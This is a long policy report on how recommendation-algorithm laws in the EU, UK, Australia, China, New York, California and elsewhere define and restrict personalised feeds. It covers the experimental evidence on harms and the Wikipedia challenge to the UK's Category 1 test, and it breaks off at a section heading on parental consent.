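These experiments changed some people's feeds while everyone else's stayed the same. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* points out that in 2020, people on Facebook's chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through ranking and then reshared. People who post also had no reason to change their behaviour. If a law moved everyone to chronological feeds, inflammatory posts might get less attention and people might write fewer of them, an effect that short trials with a fraction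 of users can't measure.

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on US survey data. These users could post, repost and follow each other. When posts were shown in time order instead of ranked by engagement, attention spread much more evenly, and the most-followed account had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But users still mostly followed people from their own party, and the link between extreme views and popularity became stronger, though it was weak to begin with (a correlation of about 0.1, where 1 is perfect).

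The simulated feed also differs from the chronological feed that most of these laws favour. Half the posts in each timeline came from strangers, and the researchers reordered only those posts. A feed limited to followed accounts would give unknown extremists less chance of being seen, so their influence might not increase.

### Children and teenagers

New York and California restrict personalised feeds to protect under-18s, but much of the experimental evidence comes from adults. The audit of Twitter, the week-long trial on X and the six-month trial on three platforms all recruited only people aged 18 or over. Children might respond more strongly or in different ways.

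The best causal evidence on compulsive use is still the 88-person TikTok study, in which people felt more in control on a less personalised feed. This suggests that personalisation contributes to compulsive use, at least in the short term, but one small study without a separate control group can't settle the question.

Surveys are less helpful than experiments for establishing cause. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and examined the viewing data of 107 of them. Those whose answers suggested addiction watched more and kept returning throughout the day. The feed may have caused this, or people prone to compulsive habits may use TikTok more. Likely addicts were also fairly hard to identify from their usage alone, so screen time is a poor measure of the problem.

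There is even less evidence that ranking, rather than social media use in general, affects mood. The X and three-platform experiments found no effect on wellbeing, and the anger and sadness in the week-long trial were brief. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a research review, argues that public debate usually confuses the effects of algorithms with those of time spent on social media. Its main example is Facebook's spread across US colleges between 2004 and 2006, when recommendation algorithms played no role on the site. Starting to use Facebook had a moderate effect on students' depression and a small one on their anxiety.

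The link between personalised feeds and sleep is mostly an inference. Personalisation keeps people on video apps for longer, and some of that extra time may come late at night. But the trials on TikTok and Douyin mainly measured usage, mental health and political views, so they provide little direct evidence about sleep.

Teenagers' own accounts are closer to what lawmakers fear. *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* reports on interviews with 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19, who brought screenshots of their TikTok and Instagram recommendations. Participants said that the feeds showed them more of whatever they engaged with, and that their mood and their recommendations reinforced each other. They felt they had little control even though they understood how the system worked. *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, apparently based on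 the same interviews, adds that recommended posts also had benefits and that participants thought younger teenagers were more vulnerable.

These interviews support the argument that a run of similar posts can do harm even when each one is innocuous. They can't establish how often that happens. Nor can they establish whether ranking is responsible, because a teenager who follows twenty dieting accounts would see a similar run of posts in a chronological feed.

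### Which harms a law on ranking would reach

The evidence for a law restricting personalised feeds is strongest on reducing the time people spend on video apps. There is much less evidence that such a law would also reduce compulsive use. Some evidence suggests it would reduce angry political posts, though the best of it comes from Twitter. The experiments so far give little reason to expect a large effect on teenagers' mental health in general.

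Other harms don't depend on ranking. People can compare themselves with their friends on a chronological feed, as college students presumably did on early Facebook, and those who want hateful material can follow accounts that post it. Without ranking, Facebook users would also see more from untrustworthy sources unless Meta found another way to limit them, and some would move to other apps, which a law might not cover.

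The timing of a restriction may matter as much as its wording. If the pattern on X holds elsewhere, a 16-year-old moved to a chronological feed after years of recommendations would still follow accounts the algorithm led them to, while a child who started on a chronological feed would choose accounts without that influence. The X experiment measured political opinions over seven weeks, so it does not establish whether the same is true of dieting videos or compulsive scrolling.

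## How laws define a recommendation algorithm

Legal definitions of a recommendation algorithm differ so much that a list of posts in date order is a recommender system under one law and exempt under another. Lawmakers have to describe the feed they want to regulate in words that will also apply to wikis, search boxes and products that don't exist yet.

### Definitions that cover almost any ordering

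Article 3(s) of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* by the compliance company Prighter, defines a "recommender system" as a fully or partially automated system that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information in its interface. This includes ordering search results and "otherwise determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed". The quoted phrase covers nearly all automated sorting, since every list has an order.

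The word "prominence" may extend the definition further. *DSA Recital 70*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "distinguishing through text or other visual representations" as a way of curating information. Software that puts a coloured box around some posts could therefore count as a recommender system, even if it doesn't change their order. The law firm Freshfields also calls the definition broad in *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), and lists personalised ads and suggested groups among the things recommender systems shape.

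The UK defines a "content recommender system" in the *Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold Conditions Regulations* (2025), made under the Online Safety Act 2023. This definition, together with user-number thresholds, determines which services belong in the Act's top category. A content recommender system uses algorithms that, through "machine learning or other techniques", determine or otherwise affect how one user's content "may be encountered by other users". The phrase "or other techniques" means that a simple sorting rule can qualify. A tool that only shows people their own old photos does not qualify, because it doesn't affect what other users see.

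China's 2022 provisions define algorithmic recommendation by listing types of technology: generative or synthetic, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and dispatching and decision-making, followed by "other such algorithmic technologies" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). Personalisation is only one of these types, so a ranking that is the same for everyone can still count. Dispatching includes software that assigns jobs to workers, so the provisions also contain rules on pay and working time. None of the other laws compared here treats assigning jobs as recommendation.

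### Definitions that require information about the user

Australia's minimum-age rules use the term "recommender feature". As Gascoyne and colleagues explain, a service has one if it can select and display material based on information associated with a user's account. The government's explanatory statement gives "for you", "explore" and "discover" feeds as examples. Because the definition says "can", a service that leaves such a feed off by default still has the feature if users can turn it on.

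*Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), which added this wording, is listed on Australia's legislation register as no longer in force since 12 August 2026. Australia routinely repeals amending instruments once their changes are in the main rules, so the entry alone does not show what the main rules now contain. The government's September draft, the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), uses nearly the same definition, referring to "any information that the service has associated with an end-user's account".

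New York defines an "addictive feed" as a service, or part of one, that recommends, selects or prioritises multiple pieces of user media "based, in whole or in part, on information associated with the user" or their device, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *§ 1500. Definitions*. The definition does not mention algorithms, so an employee who picked posts by hand for one teenager would technically create an addictive feed. Even elaborate ranking software falls outside the definition if it uses no information about the viewer and ranks the posts identically for everyone. California's definition, which FindLaw reproduces, is almost the same but has different exceptions.

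### Information that lasts

New York and California exempt a feed's use of personal information if the information is not "persistently associated" with the user or device and does not concern the user's previous interactions with other people's posts.

If an app reads a phone's location, shows nearby posts and then discards the location, its feed is exempt. If it stores the location for the next visit, the feed is covered because the information persists. If the app shows someone a fourth dance video because they have just watched three, the feed is covered even if the app deletes its records when they leave, since it has used their previous interactions.

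New York's attorney general reworded this test in final rules published in July 2026, which take effect on 25 January 2027. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026), a law-firm summary, a feed now meets the definition if it uses persistent information or previous interactions. As before, a feed falls outside the definition only if it uses neither. The rules also specify that interactions on other platforms count, so a company can't avoid the definition by relying on what a child watched elsewhere. The pages and groups a user subscribes to count too, so a platform needs one of the exceptions even to show people what they follow.

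The EU, UK and Chinese definitions don't require information about the user, so persistence is irrelevant to them. Australia's definition has no separate persistence test, but it requires the information to be associated with an account.

### Whose content counts

The UK, New York and California definitions cover only feeds that contain users' content. The two American states define this content as media "generated or shared by users". A newspaper article counts once a user shares it, but a streaming service's own films do not. New York defines media as text, images or video, and California adds audio, so a feed of only users' sound clips would count in California but apparently not in New York.

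California also excludes services where users interact only to trade or write consumer reviews, and services whose feed is mainly for cloud storage.

The EU, Australian and Chinese definitions refer more generally to "information" or "material". This broader wording makes less difference than it appears to under the EU rules and Australia's minimum-age law, because both apply to services that host users' posts. But once a service is covered, a personalised row of professionally made clips can count as a recommendation.

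### Purpose and effect

None of these definitions depends on why a company built its feed or how the feed affects people. In New York, a platform that ranked posts by users' saved survey answers, to show them what they found worthwhile, would still be providing an addictive feed. Some summaries of New York's law suggest that a feed must be used to maximise engagement, which the statutory definition does not require. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026), describes the law as covering personalised feeds used "to maximize user engagement", and EPIC (2025) equates addictive feeds with "engagement-maximizing algorithms".

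Leaving purpose out of the definition makes a law easier to enforce, because a regulator can check which data a ranking system uses more easily than it can prove a motive. Leaving out effect also removes the need to prove what a particular feed did to its users. The Australian draft does this by stating that recommender features are "taken to have negative behavioural impacts". There is little experimental evidence on children, so a regulator that had to prove those impacts might often fail.

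Purpose does matter in a separate New York article on features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and like counts. In the version published by Counsel Stack, the attorney general can exclude a service that offers these features for "a valid purpose unrelated to prolonging use". China instead includes an algorithm's effects in a duty. Article 8, as translated by Toner and colleagues, forbids algorithmic models that violate laws or ethics, for example by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption.

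### New York's exceptions

New York's basic definition is broad enough to cover an ordinary inbox, so its scope depends largely on the exceptions, which a platform can combine.

The search exception applies when a platform selects posts "only in response to a specific search inquiry". A platform can therefore show matching videos to a teenager who types "guitar lessons", but the word "only" suggests that it can't reorder them using the teenager's viewing history. California instead exempts search terms that are not persistently associated with the user or device. A platform that saves every query to the user's account may lose that exception, even if it shows everyone the same results for the same query.

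New York and California both exempt direct, private communications, so a messaging app can put a user's closest friends at the top of the inbox. New York also allows a platform to show whatever is "exclusively next in a pre-existing sequence" from the same author or source. This covers the fourth episode of a series after the third, but not a playlist that software assembles while the child is watching. California's exception does not cover the next episode if it plays automatically.

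The exception for followed accounts matters most for social media. If a user has subscribed to an author, page or group, the platform can show posts from it. The user can also ask the platform to block those posts or give them higher or lower priority. The platform must not use other information about the user in either case, unless another exception allows it. It could show the posts newest first or sort them by total likes, but not rank them by how likely this user is to watch each one. The law firm ZwillGen, in *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), concludes that the definition generally excludes chronological feeds and content from followed accounts. That is right for chronological feeds, but a feed of followed accounts can still meet the definition if the platform ranks it by the user's behaviour.

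The remaining exceptions cover privacy and accessibility settings, technical information about the device, and any selection needed to comply with the law. California adds an exception for device signals that indicate whether the user is a minor.

### Followed accounts in Kentucky

Kentucky's House Bill 227 has a looser exception for followed accounts. The 9 March 2026 version (Kentucky General Assembly, *An Act relating to addictive online platforms*, 2026) would bar large platforms from showing under-16s a "profile-based feed", meaning a stream of content that the platform selects or prioritises using the account holder's personal information. The exception applies if the account holder "affirmatively selected a third party's content" for inclusion or exclusion, for example by following or blocking someone.

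Kentucky's bill does not add New York's condition about other information. Suppose a 14-year-old follows 400 accounts, and the platform orders their posts by predicted watch time. In New York, this is an addictive feed because the prediction uses the child's viewing history. On a literal reading of Kentucky's bill, the feed is exempt because the child selected all 400 accounts. A court could read the exception more narrowly, as letting a platform use the follows but not the viewing history. The wording is also unclear about a feed that mixes posts from followed accounts and strangers, although it would be odd if following one account exempted the whole feed.

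Kentucky's bill also differs in counting search history from earlier sessions as personal information, but not search terms and choices that the user expressly submits during the current session. Pauses and scrolling during the current session probably still count as personal information, because the bill includes information derived from online activity and exempts only what the user expressly submits. Another exception lets a platform use a child's age solely to exclude unsuitable content, so age-based filtering would not by itself create a profile-based feed.

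### Seven cases under six definitions

The table applies each definition to the same seven cases. The answers are based only on the wording, which courts or regulators could read differently. They cover only whether the feed or list meets the definition, not whether the service is large enough for the law to apply.

| Case | EU | UK | Australia | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
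| Chronological feed | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | No | No, unless videos autoplay | Probably |
| Page sorted by everyone's votes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Search results | Yes | Probably | Only if tailored to the account | No, if they depend only on the query | Doubtful if the service saves queries | Yes |
| List of newly created pages | Yes | Probably | No | No | No | Probably |
| Feed the user picks from a third party | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful | Depends on the data used | Depends on the data used | Probably |
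| Recommendations to a logged-out viewer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if they use earlier visits | Yes, if they use earlier visits | Yes |
| Personalised feed of AI-generated videos | Yes | Only if users made or shared them | Yes | Only if users made or shared them | Only if users made or shared them | Yes |

A chronological feed counts as a recommender system under the EU's Digital Services Act because sorting by date determines the order of posts. The Act also requires some platforms to offer a version of their recommender systems that does not use profiling, which suggests that a system can qualify without it.

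The UK wording is just as broad, but a company could argue that the word "recommender" must limit what it covers, and that sorting posts by date is not recommending them. The regulations' explanatory note makes this argument harder to make, because it describes a recommender system as any system that uses algorithms to affect how users encounter content. It is similarly unclear whether the drafters of China's rules meant "ranking and selection" to include date-ordered lists.

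Read literally, Australia's definition covers almost any service with a follow button, because the list of accounts a person follows is information associated with their account, and a chronological feed uses that list to select posts. The explanatory statement supports a narrower reading, since its examples are discovery feeds and its stated target is services designed to keep people engaged.

California's basic definition of an addictive feed covers a chronological feed of followed accounts, because a follow list is information provided by the user. An exception for requested media excludes such a feed, but the exception does not apply to audio or video that plays automatically. A strictly chronological feed of followed accounts could therefore be an addictive feed in California if its videos play automatically, but not in New York.

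The EU and Chinese definitions explicitly mention search. The UK regulations deal with search engines separately, but a search box for finding posts within a social network probably still meets the definition because it affects which posts people encounter. In Australia, search results use account information if the service tailors them using earlier queries saved to the account, but not if they depend only on the words typed.

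A wiki might list its newest articles so that volunteers can check them for vandalism. The software only sorts the articles by time, and everyone sees the same list. The EU definition covers this list, and the UK definition probably does too, because neither depends on what a list is for. The Australian and American definitions exclude it because it uses no information about the reader. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has challenged the UK regulations in court.

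Some services let users choose a feed built by an outside developer. In the EU and the UK, it is unclear whether the platform then "uses" a system that the developer designed and may run on its own computers. Under EU law it probably does, since it displays the results in its own interface. The UK definition requires a system "used by the provider", so a platform that only passes on the developer's selections has a somewhat better argument that it falls outside the definition. In Australia, the service must be able to select the material as well as display it, and a platform showing an outside feed may only display it. In China, it may be unclear whether the platform or the developer provides the recommendation service.

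New York's definition does not specify who must select the posts, so a feed that an outside developer ranks using the viewer's likes is an addictive feed. Kentucky's bill covers only content selected or prioritised "by the social media platform". If the developer's feed instead shows everyone the same posts about birds, the only personal information involved is the user's choice of that feed. New York's exception for pages and groups might cover that choice. California's text does not mention pages or groups, so the platform would have to argue that the user had requested the specific posts.

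**Logged-out viewers.** Australia's definition depends on the viewer having an account, but the EU, UK and Chinese definitions don't. In Australia, a video site could use a cookie, a small file that recognises the browser, to recommend clips to a logged-out child without those recommendations counting as a recommender feature. The site would still have the feature if it also personalised feeds for account holders. New York and California include information associated with a device, so cookie-based recommendations would count there. A suggestion based only on the current video is harder to classify, since opening that video may already be a "previous interaction".

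**AI-generated videos.** In the UK, New York and California, AI-generated videos count as user media if users make them with an AI tool and post them. Videos the company generates itself do not count, because California excludes the operator from its definition of a user and New York similarly excludes operators from "covered users". A service could apparently stay outside both states' definitions by generating a new video for each child from that child's viewing history, even though this would be more personal than any feed of existing posts.

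Australia's definition applies to any "material", so it would cover that service's feed if the feed used account information. The Australian draft also extends its duty of care to services that let users generate material with AI and share it on other online services. China's definition explicitly lists generative technology. The EU definition would cover the feed if the service also hosted users' content and so qualified as an online platform.

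### Broad and narrow wording

Broad wording is hard to avoid because every service has to put its posts in some order, but it also covers vote-sorted forums and wiki maintenance lists that few lawmakers were worried about. How much this matters depends on what the law requires. The EU Act requires platforms, among other things, to explain how their recommender systems work, which a site that sorts by date can do in a sentence. The UK uses similarly broad wording to help decide which services face additional duties, so it relies on user-number thresholds to keep small forums out.

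A law that restricts the feed itself needs a narrower definition. If New York had adopted the EU definition, platforms would have needed parental consent to show children even a chronological feed, and would have had almost nothing to offer children without that consent. But each element that narrows New York's definition also gives companies a feature they can change to avoid the law. For example, a platform that replaced users' posts with videos it generated itself could fall outside the definition and keep personalising its feed as closely as before.

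## Using the algorithm to decide which services are covered

The United Kingdom and Australia both have laws that cover certain services partly because they use recommendation algorithms, but most of the resulting duties don't concern the algorithms. In the UK, a large service with a recommendation algorithm has to offer identity checks and protect journalism. In Australia, a social network with one has to stop under-16s from holding accounts.

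### The UK's Category 1 test

The UK's Online Safety Act imposes basic duties on services where one user's posts can reach another, such as assessing the risk of illegal content and running a complaints procedure. Services in the top tier, Category 1, have additional duties. The UK Government's *Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold Conditions Regulations 2025* (2025) set two alternative tests for Category 1. A service qualifies if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users and uses a content recommender system. A service with more than 7 million also qualifies if it uses a recommender and lets people forward or share users' posts on the service. User numbers are averaged over six months.

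Category 1 services have extra duties, which Johnson (2025) listed in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, the High Court judgment on Wikipedia's challenge to the test. A Category 1 service must let users choose whether to verify their identity, and let adults filter out people who have not. It must protect users from fraudulent advertising, apply its own terms consistently when it removes posts, and publish an annual transparency report. It also has duties to protect free speech. Draft rules would give news organisations more say when a platform moderates their content, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026).

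Few of these duties concern ranking. Officials told ministers that Category 1 was meant for services with significant influence over public discourse, and a recommender counts as a sign of that influence under the test. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, was still consulting on the duties in July 2026, and they should start to apply in 2027.

### Why Ofcom chose recommenders and sharing

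The Act required ministers to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" posts spread on a service. Ofcom therefore examined six functions, including forms of livestreaming and resharing, along with recommender systems. It concluded that recommenders and resharing mattered most. A recommender puts posts in front of new people, who can then pass them on if the service allows sharing. Ofcom judged that a recommender alone was enough on a service used by about half the UK population, which is the basis for the 34 million threshold. It thought a service with 7 million users, about a tenth of the population, needed both features for posts to spread as widely. It expected 12 to 16 services to qualify.

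This reasoning is plausible for a typical social network, but Ofcom had studied the features in general, not how each service used them. In March 2024, officials asked whether the regulations could leave out some kinds of recommender. Ofcom replied that there was very little information on how recommenders worked across different types of service. To learn more, it would have had to demand information from companies, and it believed it could not do this kind of research until the first regulations were in force. Ministers therefore had to set the test before Ofcom could gather the evidence to refine it.

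In April 2024, a group of mid-sized platforms that included Wikipedia's owner had already complained that the definition would cover almost any service that organised content. They wanted exemptions for recommenders that promoted safe material, reflected past purchases or played only a minor part in the service.

Ministers also had doubts about the test. One secretary of state worried that it would cover Amazon but not Pornhub. After the change of government in July 2024, Baroness Jones, a minister in the department, raised the same concern about Google Maps, Google Photos, Amazon and eBay. Officials considered exempting charities or services without paid advertising, counting only the people who used a recommender, and covering only recommenders that were "integral" to a service. They advised against all of these because changing the test without more research might create loopholes. Jones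 agreed "reluctantly", writing that "our hands are largely tied by the constraints of the Act".

### Why Wikipedia feared inclusion

About 26 million people in the UK use Wikipedia each month, by its own estimate, which is well above the 7 million threshold. Most of them see only the pages they look for. But on a broad reading, several of the site's tools could count as recommenders, including its search ranking and the New Pages Feed, which volunteers use to check new articles. The feed's software lists and sorts them, predicts their quality and tags those without sources. Wikipedia also has a short-link generator and a "cite this page" tool, which might count as ways to share content.

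The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, was most concerned about the identity filter. Many of the Category 1 duties require only proportionate measures, but the duty to offer this filter has no such limit. On a social network, a filter can hide an unverified person's posts and leave everyone else's intact, but Wikipedia's articles have many authors. Users have edited the one on Queen Elizabeth II more than 18,000 times, and 11 people wrote its first sentence. Removing the unverified authors' words would leave text that makes no sense.

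The Foundation said it might instead have to switch off important features or limit UK access to 7 million readers, about a quarter of the current number. An anonymous volunteer who had made almost 140,000 edits, whom the court called BLN, joined the case. BLN gave evidence of threats against Wikipedia's administrators, who could be identified if they had to register their identities and the data leaked.

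The Foundation also argued that Wikipedia was low-risk. In 2024 the Foundation received 664 takedown requests across all its projects and had to comply with four. That year, TikTok took down 63,723 items after 375,899 reports of illegal content. The comparison is rough, because TikTok is a very different service and user reports are not the same as takedown requests. The government did not challenge the evidence.

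### What the High Court decided

The Foundation sued in May 2025. It argued that the secretary of state had failed to consider recommenders that play a minor part in a service and do nothing to make posts go viral, such as a list for moderators. It also called the test irrational, partly because the test didn't factor in how long people spend on a site. Wikipedia's users spend an average of around 18 minutes a month there, compared with 32 hours for sites owned by Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

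Johnson rejected both arguments in August 2025. The Act required only a general assessment of how features affect the spread of posts, and ministers had made one, knowing that Wikipedia might be an outlier. A government can reasonably choose a broad rule, even if it covers some harmless services and misses some harmful ones. Nobody had proposed a detailed alternative, and the Foundation had not explained how to distinguish an "integral" recommender from a minor one.

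The judge accepted one of the Foundation's points. Broad rules usually suit systems that handle huge numbers of cases, such as benefits and immigration, but Category 1 was likely to contain fewer than 20 services, few enough for a regulator to assess individually. Parliament, however, had required general criteria based on user numbers and features, so Ofcom did not have that choice. The point is therefore a better criticism of the Act than of the regulations. Individual assessment would probably have spared Wikipedia, but it would also have given officials more discretion over which platforms faced duties affecting speech.

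The Foundation's human-rights claims failed largely because of how it argued the case. It told Ofcom in May 2025 that Wikipedia did not meet the Category 1 test, then told the court that Wikipedia was "likely" to meet it, without asking the court to rule on whether it did. Johnson held that the claimants could not be victims of a rule if they did not argue that it applied to them. Johnson also refused to let them argue that the law should treat charities differently from large technology companies, because being a non-profit does not limit a site's potential influence on public discourse.

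Neither side had asked the court to decide whether Wikipedia was in Category 1, so that decision remained with Ofcom. The answer depended partly on whether volunteer moderators count as "users" when they moderate. If they do not, Ofcom could ignore tools that only moderators see. Ofcom could also read "recommender" to mean a system that recommends posts to users generally.

Johnson also left open whether the Category 1 duties would violate Wikipedia's right to freedom of expression. The judge suggested that Wikipedia could comply by showing people who turned on the identity filter only pages whose current text came entirely from verified editors. They would see a small part of Wikipedia, and few people might choose that. The ruling did not give the government a "green light" to impede Wikipedia's operations. If the duties made it impossible for the site to continue, ministers might have to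 change the regulations or exempt services like it.

### Ofcom's register

Ofcom sent companies provisional decisions in March 2026 and published the results in July. Its *Register of categorised services* puts 11 services in Category 1: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. Wikipedia is on a separate list of "emerging" services, which have no extra duties. That list includes any service with at least 25.5 million UK users, three-quarters of the higher threshold, and any with at least 5.25 million that has both a recommender and a sharing function.

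In *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, the Foundation's lawyer, Bradley-Schmieg (2026), attributed the outcome to "a novel reading of the law". The Foundation still wants a permanent exemption because Ofcom could reassess the site at any time.

Ofcom did not explain its decisions when it published the register, but part of its reasoning can be inferred from the two lists. Wikipedia is on the emerging list because of its user numbers alone. It has far more than 7 million users, so Ofcom must have concluded that it lacked a recommender, a sharing function or both. If it lacked only the sharing function, Wikipedia would enter Category 1 on passing 34 million users, about 30% above its own estimate of its current audience. If Ofcom found no recommender, user growth alone would not put Wikipedia in Category 1.

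Apple's iMessage and Meta's Messenger are on the emerging list for the same reason as Wikipedia, while WhatsApp is in Category 1. People can forward messages on all three, so Ofcom probably found a recommender only on WhatsApp, which has public channels as well as private chats. If so, the recommender condition excludes some very large services, and Ofcom reads the definition more narrowly than its literal wording, which could cover software that puts messages in date order.

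The outliers that worried ministers mostly stayed out of Category 1. EBay and Pornhub are in Category 2B, a different tier for services with more than 3 million users and direct messaging. Amazon and Google Maps are not on the register. Ofcom refused a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) for correspondence that might explain why, citing the cost.

Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) explain that the Category 1 thresholds depend only on users and features, so being in the category does not mean that Ofcom considers a service dangerous. They add that Ofcom cannot include a small service, however risky, but can still enforce the basic duties there. Companies on the register had a month to appeal, and an appeal suspends the extra duties until a tribunal decides. A company that later removes its recommender can ask Ofcom to reassess the service.

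### Australia's feature test

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required some social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. The general test covers services that have social interaction between users as their sole or a significant purpose, allow users to link to or interact with each other, and let them post material. Since an amendment in March 2026, a service must also have either a "logged-in feature" or a recommender feature, meaning one that selects material using information associated with an account.

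The logged-in feature involves three design elements, and the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Updates to social media minimum age rules* gives a reason for including each one:

- endless feeds, which keep young people engaged by showing new content with no end point
- feedback features such as like or upvote counts, which create pressure to seek approval and compare oneself with others
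- time-limited features such as disappearing stories, which create urgency and encourage constant checking

Gascoyne and colleagues explain that a service has a logged-in feature if it offers at least one of these elements only to people using an account. A forum that lists posts by date, a page at a time, and has no personalised feed would meet this condition if only members could see how many upvotes a post has received. It would not if every visitor could see the upvotes and the forum had no other listed element. If it then added disappearing stories for members only, it would meet the condition even though the upvotes remained public. As with recommender features, an element counts even if it is off by default.

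The department's reasons do not explain why it matters whether a visitor needs an account. A teenager can feel bad about a low like count whether or not strangers can see it. It probably matters because the law only restricts accounts, so it can't keep children away from an endless feed that anyone can scroll without logging in.

The amendment made no difference to the 10 platforms that the eSafety Commissioner already considered covered. The new condition could not bring in more services, and it would have removed a platform only if it had neither a recommender feature nor a logged-in one. Large social networks usually have personalised feeds, and many reserve at least one of the listed elements for account holders. The amendment is therefore more likely to exempt small, plain forums than any major platform.

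Other parts of the Australian law exclude far more services. According to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age*, under-16s can still use messaging apps, online games, professional networks, and services primarily for education or health support. The eSafety Commissioner currently regards Roblox as mainly a gaming service, so it falls outside the minimum-age rule regardless of what it recommends. In the UK, Roblox and WhatsApp are both in Category 1 because the test for that category does not depend on a service's main purpose.

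### New Zealand's bill

New Zealand's government introduced a similar bill in August 2026. New Zealand Parliament's *Online Safety (Minimum Age and Child Safety Risk Assessment) Bill* (2026) would set an age limit of 16 on certain platforms. The government calls these platforms high-risk, and they include Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, X and Facebook, according to News Wire's *Social media ban for under 16s introduced* (2026). The platforms would have to take reasonable steps to check that users were over 16. They would also have to regularly assess the risks they create for children and report on their efforts to reduce them. Australia's minimum-age rule does not require these assessments or reports.

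The governing New Zealand National Party says the bill covers the same platforms as Australia's law, plus social AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time would not meet Australia's general test, which requires interaction between users. New Zealand's criteria must therefore be broader than Australia's, at least for these products.

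Two of the three governing parties refused to support the bill, and Prime Minister Christopher Luxon conceded that it would not have its first reading before the parliamentary term ended (Graham-McLay, *New Zealand's prime minister proposes banning children from using social media*, 2026). The next day, the opposition Labour Party promised to support the bill at first reading so that a committee could improve it, but did not commit to passing the final version (New Zealand Labour Party, *Labour clears way for social media bill to go to select committee*, 2026). At the end of August the bill was still waiting for its first reading.

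### One service under both tests

Lantern is a hypothetical photo-sharing network with 9 million monthly users in the UK and 2 million in Australia. Its main feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, a page at a time. A separate "discover" feed recommends photos based on what each member has viewed. Members can reshare photos, and only members can see like counts. Lantern has no disappearing posts, and its main purpose is social interaction. The table shows how changes to the service would affect its legal position.

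| Version of Lantern | UK Category 1 | Australian minimum age |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Yes | Yes |
| No discover feed | Unclear | Yes, because of like counts |
| No discover feed, and like counts visible to everyone | Unclear | Probably not |
| Discover feed kept, resharing removed | No | Yes |
| As described, but with 500,000 users in each country | No | Yes |

In the UK, the effect of removing the discover feed is uncertain. The date-ordered feed fits the literal definition of a recommender, but Ofcom's treatment of iMessage and Messenger suggests that it might not count. In Australia, the removal would not be enough to take Lantern outside the rule, because Lantern still shows like counts only to members. Making the counts public as well would probably be enough, unless a regulator decided that using a follow list to select posts was itself a recommender feature.

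Lantern, with 9 million users, can leave Category 1 more easily by removing resharing and keeping its discover feed. It would still have a recommender, the feature that Ofcom thought brought posts to new audiences, although Ofcom also judged that a recommender alone might not spread posts widely on a service of this size.

A service with few enough users falls outside the UK's extra duties, but Australia's conditions include no minimum number of users. A start-up in Australia with a personalised feed and a few thousand members could therefore have to keep under-16s off its service, while a much larger forum without any of the listed features would not.

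## Restricting personalised feeds for minors

Australia's minimum-age law stops children from holding accounts, whereas New York and California let them stay on a service but restrict how it chooses posts for them. New York's SAFE for Kids Act takes effect on 25 January 2027, 180 days after the state published the attorney general's final rules on 29 July 2026. From then on, a covered platform can show a New York user an addictive feed only if it has checked that the user is an adult or has a parent's consent.

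### Who loses the feed

The main prohibition in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition of addictive feeds* (2024) applies to every user in the state. A company can't avoid it by not asking users' ages, because it must leave addictive feeds off for anyone it hasn't checked. If it checks using a method the rules allow and doesn't find that the user is a minor, the Act lets it presume the user is an adult until it learns otherwise.

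*NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) reported that New Yorkers will have to prove they are adults to keep scrolling through their feeds. This applies to personalised feeds, and an adult who refuses the check should keep the rest of the service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1504* (Public.Law) forbids companies to withhold features, lower their quality or raise prices because they can't show someone a personalised feed, except where "necessary for compliance". EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) warned that a similar exception in the draft rules could let platforms charge children or parents more.

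EPIC also proposed that platforms turn the feed off by default for everyone and check a person's age only when that person asks to turn it on. NetChoice's *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* objects that every user must hand over sensitive information so that platforms can screen out minors. EPIC's proposal would partly answer this objection, because people content with a chronological feed would never face a check. It is hard to say how many people that would be. Most participants in the X experiment were using the ranked feed, but it was the default, and some might never have asked for it.

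### What a minor can still see

Without parental consent, a 15-year-old in Buffalo can still read posts in time order from accounts they follow, search for videos, exchange private messages and watch the next episode of a series. The platform can also show them a list of the day's most-liked videos, including videos from accounts they don't follow, because a list that is the same for everyone is not an addictive feed under the New York State Senate's *Definitions*. The statute is therefore looser than Crowell & Moring's description, in which minors receive content only from accounts they follow or have selected.

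Such lists could become important on video apps, where many people follow few accounts and a chronological feed might be nearly empty. They would spare a child the run of dieting videos that a personalised feed can produce, but they would still contain whatever is popular.

The Act also does not prevent companies from acting in good faith to restrict "access to or availability of" material they consider objectionable. Chamber of Progress had warned that the law would ban algorithms that filter out hate speech. This clause addresses most of that concern, since a company can still remove a hateful post. It is less clear whether the clause covers demotion, because it doesn't mention ranking, though a company could argue that moving a post down the feed restricts its availability.

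### Consent from the parent and the child

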